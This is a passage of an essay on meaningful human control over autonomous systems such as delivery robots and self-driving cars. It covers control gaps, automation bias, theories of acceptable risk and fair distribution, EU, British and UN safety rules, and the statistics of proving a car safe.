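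Naming a responsible person in the rules does not close a control gap. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to judge before launching an autonomous weapon, including whether civilians may be nearby, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could take it over. A general without suitable training may be unable to judge these things, even if the rules require it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that training and licensing are part of designing the system. Designers also have to let users inspect the system. For example, a pilot should check before take-off whether the collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do, and he can only check this if the designers have given him a way to do it.

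Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use this account to close control gaps, although its purpose was to prevent responsibility gaps. A system can have one kind of gap without the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack anyway. They argue that the weapon tracks her bad reasons and that the attack traces back to her. The weapon is therefore under meaningful human control, even though it is a grave danger to civilians. Conversely, the library robot has no control gap if it can do no harm, even if nobody understands how it steers.

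### Whose reasons, and which kind?

The unlawful attack meets the tracking condition only because the commander's reasons count as the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but leave open whose reasons those should be. They may belong to designers or lawmakers as well as users. For instance, a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules rather than its driver's private interpretation of them.

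Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later tried to order the reasons by how close they are to the action. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, get home, be rested tomorrow and do well at work. They call the closest reasons proximal and the others distal, and suggest that a car should act on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive manually and her car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over again, because her wish to drive conflicts with her more distal reason to stay safe.

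Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the intentions and plans on this scale are the wrong kind of reason. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A *motivating* reason is what moves a person to act, which on a standard view is a belief together with a desire. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. A machine that tracked people's motivating reasons would reproduce their mistakes. Veluwenkamp adds that reasons-based theories of responsibility must be about normative reasons, because manipulated people still act on their beliefs and desires but fail to respond to normative reasons.

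If tracking concerns normative reasons, the commander's weapon fails the tracking condition, because she had no good reason for the attack. Meaningful human control then comes much closer to the moral control that a machine should emulate. However, this makes engineers' work harder, because they can ask people what they intend but have to make moral judgements to find out what there is good reason to do.

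Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking can help us decide who is responsible only if the relevant reasons are relative to particular people, like a parent's reason to look after her own child. He concludes that the framework is incompatible with theories on which everyone has the same reasons, including many versions of consequentialism.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that machines should always ignore motivating reasons. A gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. It is a terrible decision, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One can answer that the man's right to choose his own destination is itself a strong normative reason. Kozlovski also discusses the alternative of drawing explicit moral boundaries around a machine's task, so that a car would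 consider how to drive but never whether its passenger should make the journey.

### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main objection applies even to a machine that has found all the right reasons. Sometimes the reasons show neither that one option is better than another nor that the two are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law should make law the better choice, but often it would not. Kozlovski calls such cases "reasons underdetermination" and thinks they are common.

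Kozlovski argues that assigning numbers to reasons so that a machine can add them up would not solve the problem, because the numbers would be invented. He imagines an officer who must respond to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers, weighing justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could give each consideration a weight and calculate the best punishment, but the considerations have no common unit of measurement. Restricting a machine to normative reasons, or setting a boundary around its task, does not help either, because these conflicts arise among the normative reasons inside the boundary.

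Philosophers have suggested two ways to choose in such cases. One is to make the standard more precise, as one might settle whether a man is bald by defining "bald" more precisely. The other, proposed by Ruth Chang, is for a person to commit to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. A delivery robot seems unable to do this because it has no identity for its commitments to shape, so its designers would have to make the commitment for it.

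The objection also affects tracing. If a program recommends giving an organ to patient A, the doctor may have to explain why B did not get it. Telling B's family that A is younger does not explain the choice when other factors favoured B. Kozlovski worries that doctors who see good reasons on both sides will simply accept the program's recommendation and stop feeling that the decision is theirs.

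An autonomous system can avoid a control gap without finding the best option, as long as it chooses an acceptable one. Suppose a robot meets a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement and can either wait at the kerb or back up to a driveway. Each option inconveniences somebody, and no fact settles which is better. But neither poses an unacceptable risk to anyone, so neither creates a control gap. The robot's designers should still be open about the rule it uses to choose between such options and be ready to defend it. A rule that always broke ties against wheelchair users would wrong them over time, even if each choice was acceptable.

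### Letting operators object

A supervisor can correct a machine only if she can tell when it is wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that users of autonomous systems often cannot check an output independently. They suggest giving users "defeaters", which in the theory of knowledge are pieces of information that undermine a belief. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the system is unreliable in the case at hand. A *rebutting* defeater is independent evidence that its output is false. They apply the idea to an algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to classify people by risk.

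Suppose the supervisor's screen labels an object ahead of the robot as a bench. A warning that the training footage contained few objects of this shape would be an undercutting defeater. A heat sensor that detected a warm body on the "bench" would provide a rebutting defeater. The label alone gives her no reason to stop the robot, but either defeater would.

In *Design for operator contestability* (2025), Veluwenkamp and Buijsman argue that designers have a duty to make such objections possible. Operators need access to the reasons that bear on a decision, and the authority and mental capacity to act on them. The proposal connects meaningful human control with the duty of moral control, because designers must put operators in a position to do their jobs.

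European law already provides for some of this. *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) examines Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which relies on human overseers with interface tools and a stop button. A stop button gives the supervisor authority, but she also needs to know when to press it. Defeaters would help with that if she has time to read them. When a robot is two seconds from a wheelchair, she probably doesn't, and the heat sensor would do more good if the engineers connected it directly to the brakes.

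### Does adding a human reduce error?

A supervisor can close the delivery robot's gap only if she catches enough of its errors. In the earlier example, the robot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting each wheelchair user it met, and the limit was one in a million. Even if she made no mistakes of her own, she would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 errors to meet the limit. If she caught half of them, the risk would still be 500 times the limit.

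Experiments give little reason to expect such vigilance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82 to 45 per cent. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so the results reflect how people treat advice, not the quality of any real system. Radiologists also have much longer to think than somebody watching a moving robot.

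The broader evidence is mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to gain on this measure when people outperformed the AI, and to lose when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

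These experiments predate the newest AI systems, and many tested people taking advice, which differs somewhat from supervising. But they are strong evidence against the assumption that adding a human closes a control gap. In the hotel experiment, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, though a comparison only with people would have made the combination look successful, because accuracy rose from 55 to 69 per cent.

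A little algebra shows why oversight gets harder to justify as machines improve. Let e be the chance that the machine alone causes an accident in an encounter, c the share of those accidents that the supervisor prevents, and w the chance that she causes an accident by intervening when the machine would have coped. The risk with her present is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

She lowers the risk only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. If e is one in a thousand and she prevents half the accidents, she lowers the risk only if she causes accidents in fewer than about one in 2,000 of the encounters the machine would have handled safely. If e is one in a million, the limit is about one in two million. Stopping a robot is usually harmless, so w may be tiny on a quiet pavement. It will be larger where a sudden stop leaves the robot in the middle of a junction.

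### Giving up control to gain it

Ezio Di Nucci has described this situation as a paradox. Van de Poel and Sand quote his statement that "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". People introduce self-driving cars to gain control over traffic safety, and military robots to gain control over operations. Di Nucci thinks that software controls these things better than people do, and that anyone who really cares about control should therefore hand it over.

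There is no contradiction here, because a person can give up control over one thing to gain control over another. A man with failing eyesight who lets a friend drive gives up control over the steering wheel and gains control over whether he gets home safely. The delivery firm likewise gives up control over each turn a robot makes in order to have more control over how many people get hurt. Control over outcomes matters more for the duty of moral control, because the duty aims at acceptable risk.

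If the machine alone is safer, the duty can be a reason not to add a human supervisor. Suppose a robot is allowed to hit no more than one in a million of the wheelchair users it meets. Alone it would hit exactly one in a million, but with a supervisor it would hit two, because she sometimes overrides it in a panic. The firm would create a control gap by adding her, and it could not defend itself by saying that a human was in charge.

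A robot working without a supervisor must be safer for the people at risk, though, and not just on average. It may be safer for pedestrians in general but more dangerous for wheelchair users, who rarely appeared in its training. The firm could then let the supervisor intervene only when a wheelchair may be present, if the robot can at least signal uncertainty. The supervisor would also need regular practice, since people who rarely have to act may act badly when they do.

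When a firm lets robots do the steering, people at the firm still have to decide which streets the robots use, compare their accidents with what the firm expected, and withdraw them if the figures get worse. These decisions take days rather than seconds, and people can examine the evidence as they make them. If the firm automated these decisions too, it would have no independent way of finding out that the robots had stopped being the safer choice.

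## How much risk is morally acceptable?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that control gaps present "moral risks", by which they mean risks of harming or otherwise wronging someone. Other philosophers use the term for the risk of acting on a mistaken moral view. Suppose the delivery firm's directors know exactly how often their robot will hit people, and launch it because they believe that a benefit to many justifies a danger to a few. If that belief is false, they are doing wrong, and they could not discover this by learning more about the robot. Anyone who decides how much risk of harm is acceptable also risks acting on a mistaken moral view.

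"Risk" is ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes several common uses, including the probability of an unwanted event and its "expectation value", which is the probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity. The expectation value became the standard technical meaning after an influential 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. A wheelchair user has reason to care about the probability that a robot will hit her, while the firm's safety manager may care more about the expected number of injuries across the fleet. A change to the robot can lower one figure and raise the other, and much of the disagreement about acceptable risk is about which one matters.

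### The human benchmark

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the limit on acceptable risk depends on the type of agent and on the context, and that it may be stricter for artificial agents than for human beings. They don't give a figure. They suggest that people might forgive flaws that are part of the human condition but be less lenient about similar flaws in a machine that could have been built without them. For example, a human courier can't avoid getting tired or looking only one way at a time, but a firm could have fitted another camera to a delivery robot that cannot see to its left.

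Scale is another reason for a stricter limit. If one courier has poor eyesight, his colleagues can still see, but every robot in the fleet runs the same software, so if one makes a mistake about a wheelchair, the others will too.

Human performance is also an awkward benchmark because someone has to choose which humans to use. Suppose couriers injure four people per million encounters on average. Nine in ten are careful and injure one per million, while the rest drink on the job and injure 31 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4). A robot that injured three per million would be safer than the average courier but three times as dangerous as a careful one. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use a drunk driver as an example of someone with a control gap, so an average that includes drunk couriers is a poor standard for having no gap.

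MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke object that the account would allow any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people. They also take it to imply that society can then dismiss any harm such a machine still causes as an accident, and they object that nobody treats people this way. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues is still responsible if he does something wrong.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that machines may have to meet a higher standard. This addresses when a machine is admissible, but it doesn't deal with the employee, because the same objection would apply to even a very strict standard. A machine could meet that standard and still cause an injury that someone should answer for.

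The employee example covers two different situations. If he leaks a client's data out of spite, his good record is no defence. If he slips on ice despite taking care and breaks a client's laptop, he has done nothing wrong, even if he is the clumsiest person in the office. Blame depends on how he behaved on that occasion. Similarly, suppose the firm's robots injure fewer people than the limit allows, but a mechanic causes one of the injuries by ignoring a loose wheel he had noticed. The mechanic is to blame, however safe the fleet is overall. The account can accommodate this if meeting the limit is a condition for running the robots and doesn't excuse whatever happens while they run.

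A stricter limit for machines can lead to more injuries, though. Suppose a city allows robots to injure at most one person per million encounters, and so bars a robot that injures two. Human couriers will go on making the deliveries and injure four. The additional victims could reasonably object that the limit made them less safe. A strict limit is easier to defend if it is likely to produce a better robot soon, for example because the fault would take a month to fix. If nobody knew how to make the robot safer, the limit would be much harder to justify to the people whom the couriers injure.

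### Does a blameless accident show that the risk was acceptable?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks infer that a risk is acceptable if the resulting accident is blameless. The hospital robot with the undetectable crack casts doubt on this inference, and so does their own account of blame. On that account, a person with a justification does nothing wrong, whereas a person with an excuse does wrong but is not to blame. If an excused act can be wrong, the risk it imposes on others can be unacceptable.

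Coercion is one of their examples of an excuse. Suppose a gunman forces a woman to drive past a school at 100 kilometres an hour, and her car hits a child. She is not to blame, even though, unlike the hospital, she knew about the danger all along. But nobody would say that the risk to the children was acceptable.

The inference is even less reliable for machines. Minimal agents such as robots are exempt from blame, so every accident a robot causes is blameless as far as the robot is concerned. Unless "blameless" also means that no enabler is to blame, it would follow that robots may do anything. But enablers can have excuses too, as the hospital did.

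A narrower version of the inference is correct. If a driver knows the facts, acts freely, is fit to drive and does nothing wrong by taking a risk, then the risk is acceptable. But this cannot help anyone find the limit of acceptable risk, because nobody can judge whether she did anything wrong without already knowing how much risk she was allowed to impose.

### Weighing harms against benefits

Suppose the delivery firm wants to replace its human couriers with an improved version of its robot. The figures below are invented, and every injury is a broken leg.

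| | Encounters | Couriers' injuries per million encounters | Robot's injuries per million encounters | Expected injuries with couriers | Expected injuries with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | 990,000 | 4 | 1 | 3.96 | 0.99 |
| Wheelchair users | 10,000 | 4 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 4 | 1.49 | 4.00 | 1.49 |

The robot would prevent more than 60 per cent of the injuries, but a wheelchair user's risk would be 12.5 times as high as before. If she met 500 robots a year, her yearly chance of a broken leg would be about 2.5 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if she met 500 couriers.

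Under one theory, people may impose a risk if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The robot easily passes this test, since it reduces the expected harm and probably delivers parcels more cheaply. The theory is attractive because everyone's leg counts equally under it. Anyone who rejects the robot has to explain to about three walkers in every million encounters why the firm should not have spared them.

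The theory's weakness is that it does not account for who bears the risk. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, explains that people count in this calculation only as bearers of gains and losses, so a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. The theory also does not distinguish between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on someone else. In this example, the robot would remain acceptable under the theory until the risk to wheelchair users reached 301 per million, about 75 times the couriers' rate, because total injuries would not return to four until then.

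People looking for a harm can also miss it in the totals. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines groups of 1,000 people, each group exposed to a different chemical. One chemical raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent, and another raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent. Each causes about five extra cases. The extra leukaemia is statistically detectable, but the extra lung cancer is indistinguishable from chance variation. Even with leukaemia, nobody can tell which patients would have been ill anyway. Hansson argues that undetectable effects still matter, partly because they may be much larger than most people realise.

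The delivery firm could easily miss the danger to wheelchair users. If the expected number of wheelchair users injured in the robot's first million encounters is 0.5, the chance that it injures none is about 61 per cent (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). In that case, the firm's records would probably show only a large fall in injuries.

### Comparing individual claims

Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle on which somebody acts. They compare individuals' complaints one at a time, which means that many small complaints do not add up to a large one. When an action is risky, they have to decide whether to compare complaints before or after the outcome is known.

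Before the outcome is known (*ex ante*), a wheelchair user can complain that the robot adds 46 in a million to her chance of injury at each encounter. If the firm kept its couriers instead, a walker could complain of an added risk of three in a million. The wheelchair user's complaint is about 15 times as strong, so the firm may not introduce the robot. It makes no difference that walkers outnumber wheelchair users by 99 to one.

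This view is too permissive when a risk is spread thinly over many people. Dennis McKerlie raised a similar difficulty for theories of rights in 1986. Suppose a firm exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death so that their parcels arrive an hour earlier. Each person might find this acceptable, yet about ten will die.

The *ex ante* view also depends on how one divides people into groups. If nobody knew whether they would be walking or using a wheelchair, the robot would reduce everyone's risk from four to 1.49 per million, and nobody would have a complaint. But that is a poor reason to dismiss the complaint of a woman who knows she uses a wheelchair. One can also divide people more finely. Perhaps the robot recognises all wheelchairs except low racing chairs, which it always hits. A racer would then face near-certain injury, and 50 in a million would only be the average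 risk for wheelchair users.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) proposes to solve puzzles about risk and rights by distinguishing a conception of risk linked to probability from one linked to what is normal. This distinction might matter in the case of the racing chairs. A careful courier knocks someone over only when something unusual happens, such as slipping on ice, whereas the robot hits a racing chair while working as it usually does. One could therefore regard the robot's danger to racers as serious even though such encounters are very rare. In other cases, it may be hard to say what counts as normal, especially for a new machine with little history.

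If contractualists compare complaints after the outcome is known (*ex post*), the improbability of a broken leg doesn't weaken the victim's complaint. Over enough encounters, both the couriers and the robot will leave somebody with a broken leg, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal. The theory then supports using the robot, which injures fewer people, only if the number of victims may break the tie, and otherwise gives no answer. The *ex post* view may also forbid too much. Deliveries on foot will eventually leave someone with a broken leg too, and that person's complaint is stronger than any customer's complaint about having to collect a parcel.

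*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) takes another rule from this family of theories. Every road user should have the most extensive right to safety compatible with the safety of others, and any differences in safety should benefit those most at risk. An automated vehicle should therefore try to minimise the largest expected harm to anyone and keep everyone else's expected harm below an acceptable level. Under this rule, couriers are preferable to robots, because using robots raises the highest risk to anyone from 4 to 50 per million.

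Such strong priority for those most at risk can expose everyone else to much more harm. Imagine a delivery robot that never injured a walker and injured 4.1 wheelchair users per million. In a million encounters, it would prevent 3.96 injuries to walkers and cause an additional 0.001 to wheelchair users, but the rule would still exclude it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines priority for the worst-off with minimising overall risk, equal treatment, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. Whether this combination would allow the robot depends on the weight of each principle and the maximum someone has set, because minimising overall risk favours the robot and priority for the worst-off opposes it.

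### A fair system of risk-taking

Another approach starts from a right not to be put at risk. If this right were absolute, people could do hardly anything, since almost every activity exposes others to some danger. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Sven Ove Hansson avoids it by making the right prima facie, meaning that other considerations can override it. In his view, it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also gains from living in a society where people may drive.

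In this approach the robot has to benefit the wheelchair user herself, not just people in general. She seems to get a bad deal, because she faces a much higher risk so that walkers can be safer and parcels cheaper. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) lists questions that Hansson asks about any risk, including whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair. The firm might offer her free deliveries, which would give her some share of the benefit, but she might reasonably prefer a lower risk of a leg injury, especially if the firm could simply retrain the robot.

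Hansson's condition doesn't specify what "to her advantage" is compared with. A wheelchair user who goes out only once a month may be better off with delivery robots than with no deliveries, because she meets few robots and depends on them for her groceries. But she would be better off still with couriers. Comparing robots with no deliveries makes the condition too weak, since nearly any useful service would pass. Hardly any system could satisfy everyone at once if it had to match the best possible arrangement for each person. The natural comparison here is with the couriers the robots would replace, and by that comparison the robots don't meet the condition.

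### As low as reasonably practicable

In practice, safety engineers often ask whether a firm could reduce the risk further. Under the rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a firm must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than the added safety is worth. Many versions also set a limit above which a risk is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

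Suppose retraining the robot would cost €200,000 and reduce its injury rate for wheelchair users from 50 to four per million encounters. If 100,000 of its ten million encounters a year are with wheelchair users, retraining would prevent 4.6 injuries a year, at a cost of about €43,000 per injury prevented, counting only the first year. That is surely a reasonable amount to spend to prevent a broken leg, so the robot is not acceptable under the rule without retraining.

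But if wheelchair users were a hundred times rarer in this city, the same retraining would prevent only 0.046 injuries a year, at more than €4 million each, and the firm could argue that it was no longer practicable. Each wheelchair user would still face the same danger at every encounter, but would lose her protection because there were fewer people like her. Without a ceiling on individual risk, the rule therefore shares a weakness with weighing total harms against benefits. The rule also doesn't require the activity to be worth its risks, so a firm whose robots delivered only advertising leaflets could satisfy it if further precautions were expensive enough.

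*Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that criteria for acceptable risk in automated driving take several forms, such as a number of deaths or severe accidents per year, or a positive overall balance of risk, so the same risk may need more than one evaluation. The delivery robot would pass a test that required it to cause fewer injuries than couriers do, but fail one that required this for every group on the pavement.

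The theories conflict over the robot as it stands, but much less over the retrained one. If the retrained robot injured four per million wheelchair users and one per million walkers, expected injuries would fall to 1.03 and nobody would be at greater risk than before. Weighing harms against benefits favours this robot. No individual could complain *ex ante* that it was more dangerous than a courier, the highest risk to anyone would be no higher, and Hansson's condition would be much easier to meet. Engineers would still ask whether a little more money could make the robot safer for wheelchair users too. Spending the €200,000 on retraining may be the firm's most useful response to the philosophical dispute.

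### How much safer do people want machines to be?

The public does not seem to be satisfied with automated systems that are only as safe as humans. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a paper on attitudes to AI driving, describes a 2020 experiment in which respondents demanded that automated systems be substantially safer than human drivers before they considered them acceptable.

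However, not everyone judges human drivers the same way. The same paper describes a 2018 finding that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. People who are especially exposed to drivers' errors may have more to gain from replacing human drivers. Averaging everyone's demands would hide this difference, just as an average injury rate hides the danger to wheelchair users.

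Attitudes may also change quickly, and for reasons that should not affect a moral limit, such as recent news of a crash. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports a survey in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but may hand control back to the driver. It warns that acceptance may change substantially once drivers have used such cars on real roads. News, accidents and government policy may also influence it.

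A demand for greater safety can be wrong even if many people make it. Suppose people insisted that robots be five times as safe as couriers. The limit would be 0.8 injuries per million encounters, and the robot would exceed it even among walkers. If the firm kept its couriers as a result, they would break about three more walkers' legs per million encounters than the robot would, and few of the people who made the demand would be among the injured.

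One good reason for the demand, though, is doubt about the figures. Hansson argues that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose the firm claims that its robot injures one walker per million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it has made a mistake and the true rate is 1,000 per million. The expected rate is then about 11 per million (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000), nearly three times the couriers' rate, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. A similar mistake about couriers is less likely, because people have carried parcels on foot for a very long time.

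Engineers make a similar allowance when they use safety factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of bridges built to bear two or three times the greatest load their builders expect. In food safety, the highest permitted dose of a substance was traditionally one hundredth of the highest dose that had no observable effect on animals. If the public's demand works like a safety factor, it deserves moral weight, but the margin should shrink as engineers gather reliable evidence about the robot.

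People may also object that they never agreed to share the pavement with robots. Shrader-Frechette (1998) observes in *Risk* that the risks from liquefied gas facilities, for example, tend to be imposed on people, whereas those from fatty food are more a matter of choice. The lack of consent is a reason to limit the risk from robots strictly, but not by itself a reason to limit it more strictly than the risk from couriers, since pedestrians never agreed to share the pavement with them either.

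### Who may set the limit?

The delivery firm should not set the limit for its own robots. Hansson distinguishes between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* applies this distinction to automated vehicles. If the firm sets the limit, it both decides and benefits, while wheelchair users bear most of the risk.

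Letting every exposed person veto the robots would go too far, because a single pedestrian could then stop all deliveries. But a majority vote would be unfair. Replacing couriers with robots reduces each walker's risk from four to one per million, so if the encounters reflect the city's population, about 99 per cent of voters would have a selfish reason to support a robot that endangered the other 1 per cent.

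Experts cannot find the limit by measuring the robot, and even their estimate of how often it will hit people involves a choice about which mistakes are worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspected defect in an aeroplane engine, where it is better to delay the flight and find that the engine was sound than to take off with a faulty one. If a city withdraws robots only after someone has proved that they are dangerous, this robot will probably injure no wheelchair users in its first million encounters. If the firm has to show beforehand that the robot is safe for wheelchair users, the firm must test it with them. Whoever sets the limit must therefore also decide whether the firm has to prove that the robot is safe or someone else has to prove that it is dangerous.

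A public authority seems best placed to do this. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks likewise leave it to regulators to set the standards, though they note that manufacturers often take part in the testing. Hansson asks how far the people who run a risk also decide about it and whether they have all the relevant information. These questions suggest some conditions on how the authority should proceed. Wheelchair users should have a say in the limit before the robots arrive, and they should be able to see their injury figures separately, because the total would be falsely reassuring.

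The city's decision can settle some questions that moral argument leaves open. Suppose there are good reasons to reject a limit of 50 injuries per million, but no decisive reason to prefer any particular limit between one and four. If the city sets the limit at two, the firm has to comply, just as drivers have to keep to the side of the road the law requires. But the city could not make 50 acceptable by choosing it.

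## What do limits on risk require of self-driving cars?

A limit on risk matters to a carmaker only if a particular car can fail to meet it. Someone therefore has to decide which events count against the car, which drivers to compare it with and how strong the evidence must be. These choices differ between European, British and international rules, so a car could pass under one set and fail under another.

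### The legal standards

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set the criteria for meeting this standard, using accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. A footnote suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that it also rules out unreasonable risk.

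Because this figure limits deaths per hour, it is more lenient per mile for slower vehicles. A car that averages 25 miles an hour covers 250 million miles in ten million hours, so its limit is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. For a shuttle that averages ten miles an hour, the limit is one death per 100 million miles.

Because the definition refers to *overall* risk, it resembles the theory that weighs total harms against total benefits. A car could satisfy it by making its passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe. Other provisions restrict these trade-offs. If the car cannot avoid endangering somebody, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or prioritise the people inside over those outside. It must also pass specific tests, however low its overall risk is. In town, for example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses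 at up to 5 km/h. Powered wheelchairs can go faster than 5 km/h. The regulation lists wheelchair users among the people a car may have to detect, but it sets no crossing test for them, so the manufacturer has to add one.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft because it let manufacturers define the acceptable level of safety for their own vehicles, but the European Commission kept that provision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) takes a different approach to automated parking. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the car must avoid every collision with anyone who crosses its path. The Commission can demand this because the cars move at no more than 30 km/h. The regulation prepares the way for lifting a cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for these cars.

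Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This benchmark excludes drunk and distracted drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would otherwise be.

The government published a draft of the principles in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposes that self-driving cars should be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines, but the government expects a higher one to delay the cars and their benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, because early deployments in Britain will be too small to show whether a car has met one. The draft instead describes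 how the cars should behave, such as by anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law.

One of the ten draft principles is that self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This brings the British standard closer to theories that compare individual complaints, and to Hansson's fair system of risk-taking, though "disproportionate" allows some increase. The principles are not yet binding. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

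The international rules are also unfinished. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum on vehicle standards voted to adopt them in June, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls the text a draft. It becomes a UN regulation unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. The British consultation quotes the draft as requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is not unreasonable. This follows the practice of safety engineers more than any theory of how to share risk among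 people.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of p per mile. The chance that it causes none in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a record that a car with rate p would achieve at most 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p

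Statisticians call this the rule of three. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied it to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than twelve years to go that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

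Confirming the European figure of one death in ten million hours would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 750 million miles at the same speed. Showing that a car is safe for a small group is even harder. If wheelchair users account for one in a hundred road deaths, it would take 27.5 billion miles without a wheelchair user's death to show that a car kills them less often than human drivers do.

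These numbers make the burden of proof very important. Suppose a company's cars have driven 50 million miles, in which average human drivers would cause about 0.5 deaths. Even with no deaths, the company cannot prove with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are safer. A critic trying to prove that they are more dangerous would need three deaths, because average drivers would cause two or more about 10 per cent of the time, but three or more only about 2 per cent of the time. With fewer than three deaths, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses.

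If companies had to use deaths per mile to prove their cars safe before launch, no company could launch, because collecting that evidence requires putting the cars on the road. If critics had to use the same measure to prove the cars unsafe, the public would be the test subjects. Testing the cars' behaviour before launch and counting injuries afterwards avoids both problems. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a comparison with human drivers needs far fewer miles, but a car that causes fewer injuries does not necessarily cause fewer deaths.

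### What the crash figures show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published most of the evidence. America's road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace it would reach 275 million early in 2027. Driving 100 million miles without a death would prove little, since average human drivers would do that about a third of the time.

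The comparisons with human drivers therefore rely on less severe events. According to the British consultation, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent rarer, and crashes that injured cyclists and crashes that injured motorcyclists were each 82 per cent rarer. The researchers based their benchmark mainly on police crash reports for the areas where the cars ran.

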